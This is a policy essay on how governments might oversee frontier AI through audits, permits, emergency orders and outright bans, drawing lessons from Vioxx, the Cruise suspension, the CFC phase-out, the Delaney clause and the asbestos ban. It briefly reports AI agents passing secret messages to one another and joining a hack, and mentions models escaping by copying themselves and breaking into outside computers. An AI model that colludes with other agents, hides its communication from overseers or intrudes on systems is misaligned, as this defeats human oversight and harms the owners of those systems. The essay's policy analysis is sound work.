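Arnold and Llerena also describe a perverse incentive. If a company must report the findings of its risk assessments, but no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, the company can reduce what it has to report by making them less thorough.

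The public knows a good deal about the hack because OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate it. About 1,200 AI agents had found a message board and left each other secret messages there, and 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

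### What an auditor would check against

An early draft of SB 53 required an annual audit of whether a company did what its framework promised, but not of whether those promises were good enough. The California State Assembly analysis of that draft says the requirement would have started late to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement. Illinois's own law requires an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

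Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act describes an annual audit in which an outsider checks whether a large developer complied with its framework. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

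The first job is manageable. If a framework requires two people to approve access to the weights, the auditor can check the access records. The second job would require the verifier to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no profession has a standard for that. Financial auditors can disagree about a company's profit, but they have thousands of pages of accounting rules to refer to.

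*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This would expose a company that lags behind its peers. But if every developer had the same weakness, an auditor who relied on industry practice might pass them all.

Their proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance, so that nobody mistakes a light review for a deep one. The best current audits reach the first level. As a near-term goal for the leading companies, they recommend the second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, which might happen within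 days.

### Who pays the auditor

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year. After this and other scandals, Congress created a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

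The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose the auditor for some factories, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

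Congress could copy this by charging developers a levy and letting the regulator choose each company's verifier. The change might help less than it did in Gujarat, because two honest AI verifiers could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. In Gujarat, the second team could take its own measurements from the same chimney.

Independence is also difficult in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. A long waiting period might make it hard for a regulator to find enough auditors.

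Good findings also achieve little if the company can ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) reviewed 449 outside evaluations of frontier models and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so the true share left unaddressed could be lower. A law could require companies to reply to each finding in writing by a deadline, and require the verifier to check any repair.

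### The developer's knowledge and the developer's terms

The case for these rules is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, and can change a plan faster than a legislature can change a law. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to begin rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face hack, a revision reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

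Critics object that the company writes its own conditions. SB 53 makes this worse by punishing broken promises, because a developer takes on more legal risk the more it promises. A company's lawyers would sensibly advise it to keep the framework vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures.

Supporters can reply that published frameworks at least let customers, journalists and rivals see which developers promise less. A legislature can also set a minimum for what developers must promise. The EU code asks for state-of-the-art frameworks, and the July FRONTIER Act includes minimum requirements.

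Those requirements don't all have to name a safeguard. METR's complaints suggest several that concern only the quality of the argument. For example, if a company offers a survey as proof that a risk is very low, the survey should let people answer that the risk is higher or lower than 1%, and the company should question the reassuring answers as closely as the alarming ones. An official could write that rule today. It would make a weak safety case harder to pass off as a strong one, though it would not make a model safe.

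Under SB 53, a company can still publish a weak case for its model's safety and release the model anyway. If release required a permit, the regulator could return a weak case. The regulator would then have to decide how strong an argument must be, without the months of public use that helped persuade METR about Opus 4.6.

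## How quickly a permit system can correct its mistakes

A regulator who has to judge a model before the public has used it will sometimes approve the wrong one. The harm that follows depends on three delays. Somebody has to notice the problem, and somebody has to take the model out of use. The regulator also has to rewrite the rule that let it through, or the next model with the same fault will pass as well. For harm that builds up steadily, a rough formula covers noticing and withdrawing:

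harm = harm per month × (months to notice + months to withdraw)

If a model with weak safeguards helps criminals steal $10 million a month, and officials take four months to notice and two more to act, the victims lose $60 million. Multiplying monthly losses by the delay doesn't work for a harm that happens all at once.

### Vioxx after the first warnings

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attack rates of 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. Each group had about 4,000 patients, so roughly 20 people had heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a difference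 that would rarely occur by chance.

But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that Vioxx had not caused any. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. The label gained a warning about heart risks in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx.

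Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, and the FDA had the VIGOR results for 51 of them. In testimony to a Senate committee (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*), David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, used the risk levels in two Merck trials to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study of patient records had put the number at nearly 28,000. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the hearing. Even the lowest estimate averages more than 400 cases a month over the 64 months.

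Better monitoring might have found the problem sooner. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, using British medical records from the period. They compared patients' use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. This method would have shown a clear link within two years of the British launch. A second method, which compared patients with one another, would have taken three years. The researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even with that advantage, their earliest signal would have come in 2001, about a year after the FDA received VIGOR, so the longer delay was in acting on the evidence.

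Merck contributed to that delay. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how a published report of another Vioxx trial left out some of the deaths. Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug later decided whether to act against it, and he said that office usually reacted to bad news with denial. His own office could only try to persuade it. He also complained that the FDA wanted 95% certainty that a drug was dangerous before it would act, the same standard it set for accepting that a drug worked.

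Graham was a party to the dispute and his managers disagreed with him, but his complaint about proof is still a good one. A regulator that wants strong evidence before it grants a permit should accept weaker evidence for suspending one, since it can lift the suspension if the alarm turns out to be false. Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2007, when it let the FDA order label changes and new studies instead of having to negotiate them.

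### Why the car safety agency turned to recalls

NHTSA began in the 1960s by writing standards for new cars, but by the late 1970s it was putting much more of its effort into recalls. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar, and David Harfst, a lawyer, explained the change in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). To defend a standard, NHTSA had to convince judges that a device would work in cars that nobody had built yet, and it lost important cases, including those over the crash dummy and truck brakes. Recalls were easier to defend because NHTSA only had to show that cars already on the road were failing.

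In 1975, the D.C. Circuit made vehicle defects easier to prove. In a case about collapsing wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, it ruled that a significant number of failures could prove a defect even if the government had not identified the engineering fault. Judges and politicians also accepted that a company should repair its own defective products.

Mashaw and Harfst did not think this was good for safety. Defects cause only a small share of crashes, and they found little evidence that recalls had saved many lives. A good standard protects people in a crash whatever caused it. Owners also never bring in roughly a quarter to a third of recalled cars.

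An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, faster than a carmaker can recall a car. A law could also follow the 1975 ruling and let officials suspend a model after repeated serious failures without having to explain why they happened, which would be especially useful for AI because the developer often can't explain them either. But officials could use this power only after enough failures had occurred. An AI agency that could both write standards and stop models might come to wait for incidents, as NHTSA did, because courts upheld its orders more often than its standards.

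### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

Rewriting a rule can take longer than withdrawing a product, especially if the new rule has to be detailed. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Six months later, its bans on practices such as social scoring and scraping photographs of faces to build recognition databases began to apply.

The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies expected to meet these duties by following technical standards on matters such as accuracy and risk management. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, but they were not ready by then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026.

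| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The contrast shows that a government can start applying a ban before anyone has agreed how to measure a safeguard. It is weaker evidence that bans are quicker in general. Legislators had always planned for the prohibitions to apply first, and they chose practices that few companies depended on. The Commission still had to explain the prohibitions in long guidelines, which it published two days after the prohibitions began to apply, and nobody could be fined until August 2025. Companies had also lobbied to delay the high-risk duties because of their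 cost, so the missing standards were not the only cause of that delay.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to frontier AI, began on time even though the standards were unfinished. These duties mostly require developers to assess and manage their models' risks themselves, with the voluntary code of practice as a guide. So a government can require safeguards early if it leaves the details to the company, but it must then accept the weaknesses of that approach.

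Postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems can have effects that last after the postponement ends, because a system that goes on sale before the duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its maker later changes the design significantly.

### How California suspended Cruise

California has run a permit system for self-driving cars, one kind of AI, since 2014. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first to test the cars on public roads with a safety driver, then to test them without one, and then to offer them to the public. A separate commission decides whether the company may charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, although city officials objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines.

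On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV said Cruise's first presentation left out the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety.

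The DMV took 22 days to suspend the permit and spent half of that time getting the full video. It was quick because its regulations already let it suspend a permit when a company's cars were not safe for public use. It did not have to show how often such a crash would happen or find the faulty line of code. The department could also act in steps. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had asked the company to halve its fleet. In October, it still allowed testing with a safety driver. Waymo, a rival, kept its permits.

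California was much slower to change its rules. In April 2022 a video showed San Francisco police stopping a Cruise car with nobody inside to ticket. A law passed in 2024 lets officers issue a notice to the company instead, but they have been able to do so only since July 2026.

The Cruise case is encouraging for advocates of AI permits, but the circumstances made the regulator's job easier. The accident happened on a public street, in front of witnesses, and cameras recorded it. The car injured one person, and the company could take the rest of its fleet off the road. When a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, often only the developer's staff see it.

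### Emergency orders and the 18-month wait

Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", but most of its measures could not do so until they took effect. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models broadly in July 2026 and was selling GPT-6.2 by mid-November. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about 93% over the 18 months.

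Rules take time because an agency has to hire people, write standards and hear objections, and a standard written in a hurry may fail in court, as NHTSA's did. In the meantime the government would have the power to stop a model but few rules about how to build one safely, which is close to where NHTSA ended up.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, spells out how an emergency order would work.

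| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the Commerce Secretary | 72 hours |
| A provisional order takes effect | As soon as the developer receives it |
| The developer can ask for a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| The Secretary decides the appeal | 30 days after the request |
| The provisional order lapses if nothing replaces it | Usually 45 days after it began |
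| A final order lapses | After 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it |

The suspension process follows the principle that suspending should need less proof than approving. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, while a final one needs a written finding with its factual basis. Until there is a final order, the developer can go to court only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order could therefore cost a company several weeks of sales, a serious loss but one it would probably survive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. If a judge could freeze the order during the case, the model might stay in use for months.

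The July bill would make withdrawal quick, but at first it might not help the government notice problems any faster. The government would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Once a suitable verifier is licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The 72-hour deadline could therefore have little effect for about 18 months, and until then the Secretary would depend mainly on developers' own incident reports.

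The power would also cover only an imminent catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, and the DMV could not have met a test like that in the Cruise case. For smaller dangers, a legislator could add an ordinary power to suspend a model after a longer hearing.

An order to stop a model also has little effect if the developer has no way to obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability. Two departments with overlapping emergency powers might act faster than one, or they might act more slowly because each waits for the other.

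### Mistakes that nobody can recall

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them, and an order to the developer does not remove the copies. The July FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a "substantial modification" of a model, so the developer would have to publish a report on its risks. But the developer could publish the report on the same day as the weights, too late for an official who disagreed with it to stop the release. When a developer plans to publish weights, a waiting period of even a few weeks would be more useful than the fastest emergency order.

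The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a model. A thief with a one-gigabyte-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. A prompt report would still help the government warn likely targets and look for the thief, but it would not bring the model back. The same is true if a model escapes and copies itself onto other people's computers.

Under the July bill, an emergency order would cover altered versions of the model and any new model later trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would not stop an unconnected person in another country who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

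Some harms are permanent even when the developer keeps full control of the model. If a model explains to someone how to make a dangerous virus, that person still has the knowledge after the model is switched off. The rough formula does not work for harms like this, because most of the damage may come from a single event before anyone has noticed. A permit system has to be right the first time about publishing weights, and about any model that could give real help with a biological weapon. It can tolerate a mistake about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, since the developer can fix the fault and compensate the customers.

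### The regulator's money, access and independence

All of this assumes the regulator has enough staff to notice problems. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, as CAISSI was then called. It also allowed fees from developers and verifiers, and salaries above the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. The three-year total would be $300 million before fees, or 3% of the AI spending at which the July bill classes a single developer as "very large".

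Money would not help much without access. The DMV needed Cruise's video, and METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days of activity that OpenAI let them see after the Hugging Face hack. The SAFE AI draft would address this most directly by placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they would not have to wait for a report. The evaluators might come to sympathise with the people they worked beside, so the government would be wise to rotate them.

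CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A president has good reasons to want to hear quickly about a dangerous model, and the White House can act faster than an agency. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu mentions recent White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over security risks. But a centre that answers to the White House may find it hard to publish a bad result about a model that the president has praised or approved. Graham described similar pressure at the FDA, where he said his managers had pushed him to change his conclusions about Vioxx.

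The July FRONTIER Act would limit informal pressure to restrict models. Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days. The bill does much less to make a reluctant Secretary act. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would have to lift an order under specified conditions but would never have to issue one, even after a verifier had reported an imminent catastrophe.

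## How prohibitions work, and what they still have to specify

When a mistake about a model would be irreversible, an examiner has to be right the first time, and she may have no sound basis for deciding. A prohibition spares her that decision while it is in force, but legislators still have to settle its exemptions, its enforcement and the condition for lifting it. Earlier bans on chemicals show how much can depend on those terms.

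### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

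The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their production and use by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The parties could move quickly partly because the treaty required regular scientific reviews and let them tighten existing limits by vote, without waiting for every country to ratify a new text.

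The parties to the Montreal Protocol didn't have to work out how to release CFCs safely, but they did have to decide which uses were essential and therefore exempt. A use qualified only if society needed it, for example for health or safety, and there was no feasible alternative. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, users also had to take every economically feasible step to limit the use and its emissions, and they could have newly produced CFCs only if existing stocks were insufficient.

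Early exemptions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/9* covered asthma inhalers and the Space Shuttle. Inhalers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year worldwide, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998), or roughly 1% of the world's annual production before the treaty. Substitutes were reaching European patients by then, but the parties were still authorising CFCs for inhalers in 2014, according to a text hosted by Taiwan's National Development Council. By then they had made the exemption harder to renew. Under a later decision recorded by the Ozone Secretariat, a rich country had to submit a plan for ending the use of CFCs in inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug, before it could get more CFCs.

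The ban on CFC inhalers raised prices for patients because the replacements were still under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that privately insured Americans paid about $14 for a salbutamol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the CFC versions left the market.

Scientists can catch cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public.

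Every country has ratified the treaty. Ozone-depleting gases above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The agency expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The CFC phase-out was easier because hardly anyone wanted the chemicals for their own sake. A refrigerator filled with a different gas still kept food cold. Many of the substitutes warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut those too. A company that wants to build superintelligence wants the capability itself, so it may not accept any substitute.

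### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The rule is called the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, the New York congressman who pressed for it. Scientists could not name a safe dose of a carcinogen, a problem that later delayed EPA's limits on toxic air pollution. The clause allowed no dose at all, so regulators did not have to determine a safe one.

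In the 1950s chemists could detect few substances below about one part per million. By the 1980s they could often detect one part per billion, and they found traces of pesticide in food that had seemed clean. Researchers also tested many more chemicals on animals. As a result, the clause covered far more than anyone had expected in 1958, although Congress had not changed its wording.

The FDA tried to make an exception to the Delaney Clause for two dyes used in cosmetics. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. Even if everyone then alive had used the second dye, it would probably not have caused a single case. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the clause's provision for colourings had no exception for trivial risks.

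Pesticides caused more trouble. EPA could allow a cancer-causing pesticide on fresh tomatoes after weighing its benefits, but had to forbid the residue in tomato paste if processing concentrated it. The clause could therefore block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and told EPA to require a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

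The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its permission for the food dye Red No. 3 because the dye causes cancer in male rats. The FDA said the mechanism does not occur in humans, but the clause did not allow the agency to take that into account.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could become stricter over time in the same way. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would cover a system that displays even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Testers who search harder will probably find some deception in almost any capable model, and a developer that knew this would have a reason not to search. Legislators could fix this by stating how much deception, in which tests, brings a model under the ban, but they would then need reliable measurements, just as they would for a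 performance standard.

### The asbestos ban that failed in court

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. In July 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing it, in stages up to 1997. The agency acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required it to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection.

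In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. EPA had compared the ban with doing nothing, but had not shown that lesser measures, such as warning labels or limits on workers' exposure, would fail. The court also objected that EPA had not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes, including brakes that might stop cars less well. EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Some parts cost much more per life saved, including the ban on asbestos pipe, at $43 million to $76 million.

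The court's reading made a ban harder to write than a permit. To ban asbestos, EPA had to study every milder safeguard and show that none would be enough, whereas a company applying for a permit has to show that its own safeguards are enough.

For the next 25 years, EPA hardly used its power to ban existing chemicals. American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because victims sued the companies that sold it. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, though it gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to replace it. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan within weeks.

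Congress could ban an AI system by statute without having to pass a test like that, which bound only the agency. But the SAFE AI draft would leave CAISSI to decide when to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. If the final text allowed such limits only where milder measures would fail, a developer could use the asbestos companies' argument in court.

### What the AI prohibitions would forbid

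The best-known AI prohibitions differ most in how much they leave unwritten.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait, plus a pause on other advanced AI |
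| Who enforces it | Not stated | A coalition led by the United States and China | A new federal department |
| What ends it | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Several suggested conditions, with details left open | An Act of Congress for the ban, and new federal rules for the pause |

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement, an open letter, in October 2025. It is a single sentence, so it doesn't specify which scientists count towards a consensus or who would measure public support. Those gaps were sensible in a petition because tens of thousands of people could sign it without agreeing on the details.

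MIRI's agreement supplies many of the details. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police find the specialised chips that already exist, while inspectors track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their peak speed, 16 such chips would need roughly two to four years to finish a training run big enough to be illegal. People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one, which at first would require physical access to the chips.

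The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its work in other ways.

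The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They still think racing to build superintelligence is worse.

Of these prohibitions, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is before Congress. Its sponsors present it as a way to hold companies to their earlier promises to stop if safeguards fell behind (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

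The bill the sponsors introduced on 23 September is narrower than the summary they released three weeks earlier. The summary covered systems that matched people across a broad range of tasks, while the bill covers those that outperform people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill also keeps the ban on any system able to destroy or disempower humanity.

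The list of precursor traits restores much of the ban's breadth. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. The ban on possession could apply to people who had only downloaded a model. Reason also notes that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first trait.

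Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. This bill would need new drafting because the current one uses the term once and never defines it.

### A pause that ends in a permit

The bill would also immediately pause work on other advanced AI until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

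This exit condition is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the department has published its rules. But it can be met without anyone having found a safeguard that works. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. If the department wrote its rules honestly, it would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which is the question the pause had put off.

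The US government has replaced a pause on research with case-by-case review before. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department published a procedure for reviewing such experiments, though virologists still disagreed about whether they were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on such dangerous research and called for a replacement policy.

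### Does a ban only postpone the problem?

Critics say that judging whether a ban's exit condition has been met requires the same knowledge as granting a licence. To lift the ban in the Statement, somebody must conclude that developers can build superintelligence safely, and an examiner would have to reach the same conclusion before granting a licence.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and one of the Statement's leading advocates, came close to conceding this in a debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan. In the debate, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *Superintelligence*, Ball objected that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence. Tegmark answered that it doesn't, because the government could set safety standards and turn away any company that failed to show its system would stay under control. Ball said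 that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed, so his ban is in effect a licensing regime under which no company can currently qualify.

Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but he objects to a permanent American ban that only Congress could undo (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He would instead borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let companies develop the most capable systems once they proved to an independent authority that they could control them. Marcus thinks this would give companies a reason to work on the proof.

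Defenders of a ban reply that the critics overlook what happens while nobody knows which safeguards are adequate. During that time, a ban keeps the system from being built, whereas a permit system may allow it.

That argument is strong against a weak permit system but much weaker against a strict licence. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so a model could be released when nobody knew whether it was dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a model if the regulator failed to respond, and an honest regulator who wasn't convinced the model was safe would refuse, so the result would be the same as under a ban on release.

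Timing makes a bigger difference, because many licences apply only once the product exists. Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that it is dangerous to build a system and then decide whether it is deeply unsafe, because its owner will feel great pressure to use what it has paid for, and somebody may leak or steal it. A permit could also be required before training, but the examiner would then have no model to test. Aguirre's plan combines a hard cap on computation, to prevent superintelligence, with licences based on safety cases for powerful systems below the cap.

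A licensing office also has to refuse again and again. Suppose it wrongly approves one unsafe model in every 20 it sees, and that its mistakes are independent. After 20 unsafe applications, the chance that it has approved at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A ban without applications removes those chances to slip, though legislators would still face pressure to repeal it. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress blocked the ban within months. Later research suggested that the rats' tumours were weak evidence of a risk to people, but legislators did not know that when they gave way to the protests.

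The critics are therefore right about the exit from a prohibition, but mostly wrong that postponement is worthless. Delay is useful if researchers learn something during it and the law lets officials act on what they learn. Researchers did learn more while the Delaney clause was in force, but the clause did not let officials act on it.

### Writing an exit condition

A legislature could write a better exit condition by specifying who decides and on what evidence, without listing the safeguards in advance. The 1970 Clean Air Act similarly made a delay for carmakers depend partly on what the National Academy of Sciences found. For AI, Congress could require two-thirds of an independent panel to agree that a method of control works, and require the panel's reasons to be published. Choosing the panel members would become a political fight, but Congress could have it before a company had a finished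 system to sell.

MIRI's suggested conditions are more specific about the evidence required. Scher and colleagues mention a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades, and they leave the details open.

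Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that a ban can't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect that researchers will eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue group will get round the ban. They would prefer to use biotechnology to make future researchers much more intelligent, so that they could get superintelligence right on the first attempt. This replaces a standard for safeguards with a standard for the people who judge them, since others would still have to decide when those researchers were clever enough to trust. Biologists are also far from being able to produce such researchers.

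### What people would give up

In the debate, Ball described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and is better than any person at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears, and worried that a ban would cover it. Frontier models already do some of this work. Some also broke into outside computers in 2026, which suggests that a ban can't easily remove dangerous abilities and leave the useful ones.

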